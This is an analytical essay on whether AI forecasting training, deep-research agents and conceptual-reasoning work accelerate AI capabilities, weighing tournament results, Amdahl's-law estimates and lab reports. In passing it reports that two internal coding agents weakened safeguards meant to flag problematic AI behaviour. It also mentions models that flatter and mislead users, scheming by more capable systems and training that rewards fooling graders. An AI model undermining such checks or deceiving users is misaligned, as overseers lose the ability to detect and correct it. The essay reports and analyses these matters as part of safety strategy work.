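Still, the finding that this training improves forecasting is solid. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tried several scoring rules as rewards and tested the resulting models on 965 new questions. Every trained model had a better Brier score and better calibration than the model it started from.

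### Why the skill might spread, and why it might not

Forecasting gives a model practice at acting on partial evidence, as most decisions outside a classroom require, whereas mathematics and programming problems usually come with all the information needed to solve them. The blog post *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* makes this case, arguing that maths and code were the wrong path for reinforcement learning because they limit it to short, self-contained problems. The news also supplies new questions every day, and forecasts are scored against what happens, while WebGPT's human judges could reward a reference for merely being convincing.

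Chandak's team argues that a strong forecaster has to reason about uncertainty, seek out information efficiently and update its picture of the world correctly, which are all long-standing problems in the pursuit of general intelligence. The team suggests that training forecasters on a larger scale may improve these abilities broadly. It offers this as a reason to do the work, but a critic worried about accelerating AI capabilities could cite the same passage to argue against it.

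Noisy rewards are a reason to doubt that training models to forecast makes them better reasoners in general. A model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question still has about an even chance of being right, and when it is right, training reinforces the bad reasoning. This is less of a problem with hard mathematics problems, because bad reasoning seldom produces the right answer. Open-ended forecasting questions also reduce the problem, because a model is much less likely to guess a name correctly by luck.

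The supply of questions is also smaller than it looks. Developers can use past events only if they happened after the model's knowledge ends, and for a new model that period may be only months long. Any fixed set of questions also loses value as newer models come out that already know the answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on questions that are still open, which solves this but means waiting for outcomes again. No version of the method gives quick feedback on what will happen in ten years, and long-range strategy depends on questions like that.

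Finally, a model can improve its score through narrow heuristics. Most questions of the form "Will this happen by June?" resolve "no", so a model that learns to give lower probabilities will do better without having learned anything about elections or wars. Researchers can distinguish that habit from better judgement by testing the model on different tasks, but not by measuring its Brier score on similar questions.

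### What happened on other tasks

Very few teams have run such tests. Chandak's team tested its trained forecaster on three standard benchmarks unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). The model's calibration improved on all three, but the team did not claim a gain in accuracy.

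Developers could use this to reduce false answers, such as by having the model reply "I do not know" whenever its confidence falls below 10%. Calibration doesn't require the model to know or work out anything new. For example, the forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every morning was perfectly calibrated. So on Hendrycks and Woodside's account, the only transfer this experiment clearly found counts as a safety improvement.

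A separate comparison by Chandak's team gives less reason to expect broad transfer. They trained one copy of the model on 20,000 open-ended forecasting questions and another on 20,000 yes-or-no ones. The first copy improved from 19.3% to 22.4% correct on new open-ended questions, but did no better on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The second improved on the yes-or-no questions and gained very little on the open-ended ones. If practice at one kind of forecast helps little with another, it seems unlikely to help much with designing a training algorithm. Larger models may generalise better than this one, which had 8 billion parameters.

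The team also checked whether the model's probabilities for events up to 2028 obeyed the laws of probability. The model improved on most checks. For instance, it was less likely to give two events together a higher chance than one of them alone. But it got worse at the simplest rule, that the chances of something happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Violations of that rule rose by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other. A model that had become a better reasoner about uncertainty should not have got worse at the easiest check. The paper reports overall improvements in consistency of 44% and 19% in its main text, but 15% and 4% in its detailed breakdown.

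Other training projects provide less evidence. Turtel's team tested its model on Polymarket questions and Mantic tested on Metaculus questions, so neither result bears on general reasoning. Xu et al. (2026) add in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that nobody had tested whether even a model trained on tens of thousands of news questions could transfer its skill to expert tournaments or to trading with real money. A good test of transfer would also need a control. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used one for forecasting by training some models on randomised outcomes, so that they saw the same material as the real forecasters but couldn't learn from how events turned out. Testing both kinds of model on mathematics and science would show whether learning from real outcomes caused any improvement.

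On this evidence, training models to forecast does little for their general reasoning at the scale tried so far, but the experiments are small. The final training run by Chandak's team used eight high-end chips for about five days, and the training questions cost $2,200. The results kept improving as the team added questions. A large laboratory could afford thousands of times as much training, but nobody has published results at that scale.

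#### Methods can spread even if the skill doesn't

A training technique developed for forecasting, most obviously honest scoring, might help other models even if forecasting practice doesn't. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that the usual right-or-wrong rewards can worsen a model's calibration while improving its accuracy, because they treat a confident error and a cautious guess alike. Adding a Brier term corrects this, and Xu et al. report that it improves both accuracy and calibration.

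In these papers, forecasting researchers mostly borrowed their training methods from general AI research and contributed little back, so the methods aren't the capabilities externality they would be if forecasters had invented them. Chandak's team used a method that Damani and colleagues had developed for short-answer questions in other fields. GRPO came from work on mathematics. Turtel's team removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which is much the same change that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025.

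### General progress has done more for forecasting

The evidence that general progress improves forecasting is much stronger. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best bots and a team of professional forecasters answer the same questions. The main score compares the probabilities the two teams assigned to the actual outcomes, and zero means a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, when their probabilities were typically about a quarter of one percent lower.

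Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, so if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time. The professionals still have some edge as individuals, having taken the top four places and six of the top ten. Weak bots also lower a group's score, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, shows similar results. In July 2026 the institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had likely reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above them on questions from prediction platforms. Parity here means the institute could not rule out equal accuracy. Its comparison is weaker than Metaculus's because it last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate.

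Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, points out in *Not So Fast* that some of the platform questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about looking up data. It also objects that the institute hadn't ruled out copying of market prices, even though an earlier analysis had found a correlation of 0.994 between those prices and GPT-4.5's forecasts. A system that repeats the market price will look about as accurate as the market without doing any forecasting. This is a serious objection to ForecastBench's market questions, but it doesn't explain the Metaculus results, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

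#### Models, scaffolds and special training

Metaculus can partly separate the causes of this improvement because it enters its own bots, which share a prompt but run on different models. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models at both an ordinary and a higher level of reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher level. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points per question at the higher level and 4.6 at the ordinary one, where zero is the average for Metaculus's bots. Each model had the same forecasting experience at both levels, so the difference came from how long it reasoned.

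Scaffolds add to this. In autumn 2025, the top five scaffolded bots beat a plain bot with the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. The estimate of nine months comes from comparing this lead with the progress of frontier models, which were gaining about 0.9 points a month. Scaffolds have also become more important. A plain bot finished second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but the best plain bot in spring 2026 came 18th out of 173. Even so, Metaculus' *FutureEval* found that the choice of model affected bots' performance the most, and that no prompting strategy could raise a weaker model to the frontier.

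Forecasting-specific training has contributed least in tournaments so far. Mantic beat most of the professionals in the autumn 2025 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, using models it had not trained to forecast. In spring 2026, the ten highest-ranked developers who answered Metaculus's survey all used OpenAI's general models, and hobbyists had built seven of the top ten bots. Mantic's experiment also suggests that research matters more than training. Without the research phase and forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never matched the untrained model's score with research.

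One exception is Torchcast, a company whose three submissions led ForecastBench's preliminary rankings in July 2026. It combines models it has trained itself with commercial ones, so special training may now be contributing to the top results.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) attributes the models' improvement to general progress, citing their success with open mathematical problems and their ability to do a week of his research in half an hour. He had thought AI would lack the judgement people acquire by living, but he now suspects that human forecasters often use judgement as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the field's success, but he gives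 no special credit to forecasting training.

This weakens the argument that forecasters accelerate AI capabilities. A team that builds a scaffold around someone else's model improves its forecasts without making the model more capable, and teams that train their own models have so far mostly caught up with existing general models. Progress in general models could also swamp their work. Mantic's training brought a cheaper model level with Gemini 3 Pro, but the next general release could erase that advantage.

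Mantic's model may stay useful even after newer models overtake it, because it was trained separately and makes different mistakes. Averaging forecasts works best when their errors don't coincide. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found used two from its own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Improving an average in this way helps a forecasting company, but it gives an AI laboratory little help in building its next model.

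## Do research and literature tools speed up AI research itself?

An epistemic tool could bring powerful AI closer by making AI researchers faster, even if it made no model smarter. Deep-research agents are the most likely to do this, since every research project involves reading other people's work. How much they help depends on how much of a project is reading and on what else slows the project down.

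### Where a deep-research agent saves time

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, divides the work more finely because the standard American catalogue of occupations describes an AI researcher's tasks too vaguely to track their automation. Its six phases are deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing, and communicating. The entry closest to reading papers is the analysis of "external work".

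Suppose a researcher at an AI laboratory wants a model to use less memory when it handles long documents. A deep-research agent helps her most at the start, by finding forty earlier methods and listing their reported savings in a table. Its report also shows which ideas failed for others, which helps her choose one. The agent may find published code she can adapt, but for the rest she will probably use a coding agent, a system that writes, runs and debugs programs. The deep-research agent can't shorten the experiments, because their length depends on computing time. If a result looks odd, she can have it search for reports of similar results, and at the end it can draft her section on earlier work.

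### When another step is the bottleneck

Suppose the whole project takes 50 working days, a deep-research agent makes the reading five times faster, and a coding agent makes the coding four times faster. The day counts are invented.

| Step | No tools | Deep-research agent | Coding agent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding prior work | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Choosing an idea | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
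| Running experiments | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Interpreting results | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Writing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total days | 50 | 46 | 38 | 34 |

The deep-research agent makes the reading five times faster and the project only 9% faster. The general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

where *f* is the share of the time that a step takes and *s* is how many times faster the step becomes. Reading takes a tenth of this project, so even an agent that read everything instantly would make the project only 11% faster. If the researcher does her reading while an earlier experiment runs, the agent may not bring her result forward by even a day.

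One good objection to this calculation is that reading matters more as the other steps shrink. The agent saves four days whether or not researchers also use a coding agent, but once a coding agent has shortened the project to 38 days, saving those four days makes it 12% faster instead of 9%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) similarly warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It adds that computing power may also become a tighter limit.

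Reading the literature well can also keep a team from running the wrong experiment. Suppose one project in ten repeats something that another group has already tried without success. An agent that finds the earlier failure in time saves the 42 days of coding, experiments, interpretation and writing that would have followed. That averages 4.2 days per project, slightly more than the agent saves by reading faster. This may be the strongest reason to expect literature tools to speed up AI research, and measuring only reading time would miss it.

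Faster researchers also don't speed up AI progress in proportion, because progress depends on computing power too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the pace of AI progress would take staff who work about five times faster. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of staff speed, that power is about 0.43, since 5^0.43 is about 2. In the example, the researcher's own work takes 34 days, excluding the 16 days of experiments, which are mostly waiting. The deep-research agent cuts the 34 days to 30, which makes her 13% faster, and 1.13^0.43 is about 1.05. If every researcher in the field gained as much, AI would progress about 5% faster, or 7% if reading were instant.

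### How well the agents read, and who uses them

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists, including computer scientists, sent to ChatGPT. All three authors have ties to OpenAI. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. A summary of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), puts reading and learning at 28% of messages and writing and communication at 27%. Programming was not the most common use, but it gained the most in efficiency, according to the outlet's headline.

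The scientists surveyed estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as efficient at work of the same quality. This estimate deserves little weight. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. In an earlier METR trial, open-source programmers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about the same percentage.

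Checking uses up some of the time saved. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise something after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise. Nearly half of those surveyed had trouble checking the output, according to 智东西. In the worked example, spending two days checking the agent's references would cut the four days it saved to two.

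The errors can be serious. When OpenAI published case studies of GPT-5 in scientific research, it warned that the model could invent plausible citations, mechanisms and proofs, and could miss subtleties that a specialist would catch. GPT-5 is now several generations old and newer models are better, but they still make mistakes. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI describes a November test in which six models attempted real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch is a research organisation, so these tasks probably involved a lot of reading and synthesis. The results don't give an error rate for literature searches, but they suggest that relying on an unchecked report is risky.

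### What the coding agents add

The best figures on AI research itself come from the laboratories and mostly cover coding agents. OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human help. The results in the table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), except the August spending, which comes from OpenAI's September report. The dollar figures are the agents' use valued at OpenAI's list prices, not what OpenAI paid.

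| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Daily agent use, median researcher | Over $600 (August) | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th-percentile researcher | Over $7,000 (August) | $23,000 |

From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that the rise in success rates may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers gave the agents. Even so, the median respondent to an OpenAI survey said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents.

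Very little of this work involved choosing a research direction. In OpenAI's September breakdown by phase, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs then grew quickly, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few still came.

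The agents may soon take part in the early steps too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI researchers complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the initial training of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

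METR's tests show a similar divide between coding and judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best public model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

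METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task closer to choosing what to research. Its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

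There is evidence that AI assistance has sped up a whole laboratory. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. It also observed no bottlenecks that would stop the pace from rising further, a conclusion Mowshowitz (2026) highlights in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If METR is right, the worked example may overstate how much the slower steps hold a laboratory back. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check which steps METR had in mind.

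Faster reading can't explain much of this acceleration. In the worked example, even instant reading made AI progress only 7% faster, and the reading share would have to be several times larger to bring it close to doubling. A critic who attributes the acceleration to "AI research tools" is mostly describing coding agents, which companies build for commercial reasons and few people would call epistemic AI.

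### Would developers also become wiser about safety?

Even a small speed-up could do harm if it helped people who ignored the risks. Gooen replied that the same tools would also make developers, and the people able to stop them, wiser about safety. He said the answer depended partly on whether developers would integrate the tools into their work much better than everyone else, and whether the tools would convince developers of the risks or help them with safety.

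AI developers have integrated AI quickly. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, whereas the company's programme for academic scientists offers many of them a free ChatGPT Plus subscription. These figures cover all kinds of AI work, but a laboratory that gives its staff this much access to coding agents is unlikely to limit their literature searches.

Gooen's argument is weaker on what developers do once they understand a risk. On the same holiday weekend in September, OpenAI published its account of how AI was accelerating its research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI conceded in its account that it did not yet know how to reach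 full self-improvement safely, but it kept its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A better research assistant would probably not have given the company a more alarming warning than those it was already publishing.

A laboratory may keep racing even if it understands the risk. Suppose two laboratories agree that the chance of disaster is 10% if both carry on, 9% if only one does, and 2% if both slow down. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk by one percentage point and gives up much of its market. Better forecasts would give both laboratories more exact numbers, but neither would have a reason to slow down first. The forecasts might help them negotiate a joint slowdown, reducing the risk by eight points, but each would also need a way to check that the other was complying.

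OpenAI's conduct last summer gives Gooen some support. After an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and tightened its research environments. EconoTimes reported that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area tracked. The figure measures effort, and OpenAI attributed the rise partly to new hires and partly to the aftermath of the incident. The company did respond to evidence of danger, but that evidence was an accident at its own laboratory, and Gooen's case depends on companies responding to a forecast or a literature review before an accident happens.

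Restricting one model can also shift work to others. In August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run Astra because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss because those models already used far more computing power. The restriction may well have made the research safer, but the total amount of research barely changed.

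The people who could stop a laboratory don't learn everything that it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep back information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, but the redactions leave legislators and rival companies knowing less about the danger than the laboratory does. Tools that speed up reading won't help them with this, because they aren't allowed to see the redacted evidence.

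### Safety research and capabilities research as customers

Safety researchers use the same tools, and they may gain more from faster reading than capabilities researchers do. Many safety projects use small models and spend less of their time on experiments and more on concepts and interpreting results. Much of the literature is public. Capabilities researchers at a large laboratory depend more on computing power and on results that their employer and its rivals keep secret. A tool that searches published papers can't find those results.

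Suppose a typical safety project also takes 50 days, with 10 for finding prior work, 8 for coding, 6 for experiments and 26 for everything else. The deep-research agent cuts the total to 42 days and the coding agent to 44, compared with 46 and 38 for the capabilities project in the earlier table. Suppose also that without any tools a dangerous capability would arrive in month 24 and the method that protects against it in month 30, and that each field speeds up as much as its typical project.

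| Tools in use | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 24.0 | Month 30.0 | 6.0 |
| Deep-research agents | Month 22.1 | Month 25.2 | 3.1 |
| Coding agents | Month 18.2 | Month 26.4 | 8.2 |
| Both | Month 16.3 | Month 21.6 | 5.3 |

On these assumptions, deep-research agents halve the unprotected period and coding agents lengthen it by about a third. The direction of these effects matters more than the exact numbers, and it depends on whether safety researchers spend a larger share of their time reading. A shorter unprotected period is also little help to anyone who needs calendar time for something other than research, since the danger comes sooner in every row with tools.

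At any given step, a tool may help safety research less than capabilities research, and equal gains are the most favourable assumption for safety. Capabilities researchers can often check an agent's work against a benchmark score, but a safety researcher who asks whether a model is hiding something has no such score. METR tried and failed to get useful evaluations out of models, which suggests that agents are weak at this sort of work. Agents can also create more safety work. According to an incident report OpenAI published in October, two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

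The advantage from reading could also shift to capabilities research if the agent reads a laboratory's private records. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since its records began in January 2025, and many of the results will never appear in a paper. An agent that searched all of them could show a team that a colleague had already tried its idea and why it had failed. Only the laboratory's staff would benefit, and most of what they read would be about making models more capable.

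## Can AI get better at understanding the world without getting better at building AI?

Most of the acceleration argument fails if AI can become better at understanding the world without becoming better at building new technology. Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought lists forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy as kinds of understanding, and coding, AI research, biological research and robotics as kinds of building. He suspected, without being confident, that it would be good for AI to be strong at understanding relative to building. New technologies cause accidents and reach people who misuse them, and better understanding might prevent some of the harm. But people can act on this only if the two kinds of work need different methods.

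### Four differences and their exceptions

Finnveden proposed four differences and granted that all of them have exceptions.

Building AI usually provides better feedback than trying to understand the world. A programmer runs the code and sees whether it works, while a diplomat who recommends a treaty may never learn what would have happened without it. But someone who forecasts next week's by-election gets a clear answer within days, whereas an AI laboratory that chooses the design of its largest training run may wait months for a result and probably can't afford a second run for comparison.

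Builders can also rely more on precise mathematical models, such as those engineers use to calculate the load on a bridge. No one can calculate the outcome of a coup that way. But some facts about society are predictable. Demographers know roughly how many 40-year-olds a country will have in 2050, migration aside, because all of them are already alive. Even among builders, AI developers can predict how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next word, but they are much worse at predicting which new skills it will have.

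Technology tends to divide into specialised parts, while understanding the world tends to need messy information from many fields. A chemist can improve a battery without knowing who will buy the car, but predicting whether a country will ban petrol cars takes economics, party politics and some chemistry. AI doesn't fit this pattern well, because changing the text a model learns from can affect its coding, politeness and honesty all at once. Nor does flood forecasting, which can be done well with little more than data on rainfall and river levels.

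Finally, Finnveden thought that technology was typically less political, so people trying to understand the world have to correct for bias more often than people building technology do. But debates about the foundations of decision theory aren't partisan, and engineers who judge whether their employer's model is safe to sell may own shares in the company, which could bias their judgment.

Feedback seems to matter most to how good AI gets at a task. Forecasting clearly requires understanding the world, but its answers can be checked, and AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. Designing evaluations of AI models is technical work without checkable answers, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The more important division may therefore be between work that a program can check and work that it can't, and both categories include some work on understanding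 the world and some on building AI. If so, training that makes AI reliable on work that can't be checked would help a foreign ministry but also help an AI laboratory choose its next research project.

Finnveden's own proposals mostly address this kind of work. He wanted to use forecasts of events 1 to 12 months away as a testing ground for forecasts of events much further away. Researchers would tell AI systems to use different kinds of argument, see which produced the best forecasts, and apply the lessons to questions that won't have answers for years. He wanted these lessons in a form people could understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. An AI system trained on no text from the last 30 or even 300 years would be an excellent test subject, but there is so little older text that training one would require a lot of artificial text. He advised against research on how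 to train models on artificial text because it would be very useful for AI capabilities.

### Measuring conceptual reasoning

The most active dispute is over whether AI can get better at conceptual reasoning without getting better at building AI. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* defines conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions that have no accessible ground truth and no practical, agreed method for reaching the right conclusion. Philosophy is the standard example, but forecasts of the far future and many questions about AI safety also qualify.

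Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined three tests into a score on which random guessing earns 0:

- Judging arguments (60% of the score). A model reads a position and an argument against it, then rates the argument. It scores well if its ratings resemble the researchers' own ratings of 1,461 such arguments.
- Consistency (20%). The team checks whether a model's answers contradict each other, much as Chandak's team did with its forecaster.
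- Decision theory (20%). The model answers 407 multiple-choice questions, about situations in which someone can predict its behaviour or it has to deal with near-copies of itself.

Because human ratings are noisy, the team expects a perfect judge of arguments to score only about 85 on that test, so the maximum score for the whole index would be about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

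Some results suggest that conceptual reasoning is partly separate from other abilities. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each led their own company's models on many outside benchmarks, but not on this index. Refusals don't explain why Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5, because the team substituted Opus 5's answers whenever Fable 5 refused.

Over longer periods, conceptual reasoning has improved along with models' other abilities. The scores of the companies' most capable models have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Either general progress also improves conceptual reasoning, or companies have been training for both. The team loosely expects models to start approaching the maximum score on the argument test in about a year, so a project that improved this skill now might not stay ahead of ordinary models for long.

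The decision-theory test also suggests that checkable answers matter more than the subject. Its questions are philosophical but have correct answers, and Fable 5 got 98% of them right, while the best models are still well below the ceiling at judging arguments. However, the multiple-choice questions may be easier. The argument test also has a weakness, because Cooper rated nearly all the arguments and a high score therefore partly means agreeing with her. Still, the researchers who rated the same arguments agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them.

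*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) opposes improving AI models' conceptual reasoning, but still describes their weakness at it as "almost orthogonal to overall capabilities", meaning that one can change with little effect on the other. On this view, the weakness helps keep current AI systems safe, so the danger of fixing it comes much more from what a misaligned AI would do with better reasoning than from faster AI research.

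### Why safety researchers want it

Many safety researchers expect that people will eventually have to hand over much of the work of managing AI to AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes what those systems would need. They would do nearly all the work of making their successors safe and decide when to build more capable ones. As well as being good at AI research, they would have to handle conceptually confusing problems, anticipate safety issues and make good strategic decisions with little feedback, on tasks where people couldn't check their work effectively.

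The essay recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than they need to be, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme against the people relying on them. It suggests systems no smarter than the best human experts, though these might still run more than 30 times as fast as a person. The plan therefore benefits from anything that improves judgement without raising general ability.

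It doesn't need an AI that understands the world but can't build AI, though. The systems it describes could already automate AI research, so only their judgement would have to catch up. Some spillover from judgement to AI research would matter less once such systems exist, because it would strengthen a skill they already had. Spillover does more harm today because it brings those systems closer.

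Redwood Research also expects that extra thinking, as opposed to extra computing power, will do more for judgement and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) than for general capabilities. If so, understanding should become easier to improve relative to general capabilities as AI systems do more of the thinking while chips stay scarce. The essay doesn't rule out the opposite, that keeping AI systems trustworthy takes ten times as much effort as making them more capable.

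### Do the same weaknesses hold back both?

A critic on LessWrong called this whole family of proposals a bad bet. The critic thought current AI systems were bad at AI research and alignment research for similar reasons, including poor judgement of evidence, trouble with messy concepts and unreliable work where there is no ground truth. Fixing these problems for safety researchers may also fix them for AI developers.

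The critic also argued that improvements in one area spread to others. Training on logic problems has raised models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, led to reasoning models. Neither example shows that practice at philosophy would help with AI research. Logic and mathematics are similar skills, since both are deductive and easy to check, and researchers used step-by-step reasoning to raise arithmetic scores from early on. The prompt is still a good warning that other developers can easily copy a technique, because this one was only five words long.

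A researcher who had worked on a decision-theory dataset had heard from people who work on AI capabilities that training on one type of task typically doesn't generalise very far at smaller scales. Those people often thought a philosophy dataset would be too far from what models do for customers to help much. In the forecasting experiment by Chandak's team, practice at one kind of question likewise helped little with another. The researcher said there were several exceptions to this pattern, including step-by-step reasoning.

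The reply compares philosophy to Ainu, a language of northern Japan with very few speakers. A model could get much better at debating ethics in Ainu without getting much better at it in English. Similarly, a model may have a general skill but fail to use it on an unfamiliar subject. While working on the decision-theory dataset, the researcher sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 reason as if zero were greater than one, and didn't remember these models making such mistakes elsewhere. A few examples might teach a model to apply its ordinary arithmetic to decision theory, which wouldn't improve its arithmetic in general.

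That is an anecdote about old models, but it describes a plausible way to improve one skill without changing the others. It also partly meets the critic's condition for reconsidering, which was evidence that a narrow skill can improve without a more general mechanism behind it. Moral philosophy may be an especially clear example of a skill that can be improved separately. The researcher pointed out that normative questions, unlike most questions in AI research, can't be reduced to predictions about the world.

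#### Would philosophy make AI more inventive?

The critic was most worried about general conceptual ability, which might help a model design new architectures or choose promising research directions. The researcher thought philosophy would be a strange way to teach this. A developer can have a model attempt a programming problem a billion times and use an automatic checker to find the one attempt with a clever new idea. Nobody can do this for a philosophical problem, so training would probably reward confusion or tricks that fool the grader.

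This reasoning is convincing for ideas that a laboratory can test cheaply. It is less convincing for experiments that a laboratory can afford to run only once, because the laboratory then has to choose among them by argument, much as a philosopher or a strategist does.

#### Datasets and techniques

The researcher agreed that training techniques spread by default, and preferred to work on materials. A team could record philosophers' discussions, write test questions, or do the tedious work of adapting an existing grading method to philosophy. A collection of arguments about personal identity helps an AI laboratory only if the skill a model learns from it transfers to other work. But if a new technique for training models on work that can't be checked succeeds, a laboratory can apply it directly to its own problems of that kind.

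The researcher suggested that some techniques might favour philosophy. Grading by another AI model is probably worse than automatic checking, so better AI graders would mostly help in fields where automatic checking is impossible. But parts of AI research also lack automatic checks, and better graders would help there too.

#### Is skill the obstacle?

Better reasoning may also do less for safety than its supporters hope. The critic expected a handover to AI to be limited more by trust than by skill, since current models can still flatter and mislead their users. More capable models would probably acquire the skill anyway. The researcher answered that current models are aligned well enough for ordinary improvements to make them more useful, and that Claude Opus 5.5 was much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1. That is a good reason to expect better assistants, but it is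 weaker evidence that people could safely stop checking their work, which a full handover would require.

### Opportunity costs

The researcher's main defence is that AI companies already work so hard on coding and AI research that a small outside team can hardly improve models at either. This defence doesn't depend on a clean separation between understanding the world and building AI. If the team's work overlaps with the companies' work, the main downside is that the team could have spent its time on something more useful. The researcher considered this a stronger reason to avoid skills that serve both purposes than the danger of speeding up AI.

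A small calculation shows why. Suppose every doubling of the effort spent on a skill brings the same improvement. If others already spend *E* and a team adds *x*, the team contributes

log₂(1 + *x*/*E*) doublings

Suppose companies spend $1 billion a year on the skills behind AI research and $2 million on philosophy, and an outside team spends another $2 million on philosophy. The team doubles spending on philosophy. Even if every dollar it spent helped AI research as much as a dollar of the companies' own spending, it would add only about 0.003 of a doubling to AI research, roughly 350 times less.

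These sums are invented, but any large difference in spending gives a similar answer. The calculation assumes that progress comes steadily from spending, but a small team might have an idea the companies had missed. If the team had a 1% chance of finding a technique worth a full year of the companies' spending, its expected contribution to AI research would be $10 million, five times its own budget. Feedback training may have been such a technique, if Habryka was right about how much investment it attracted.

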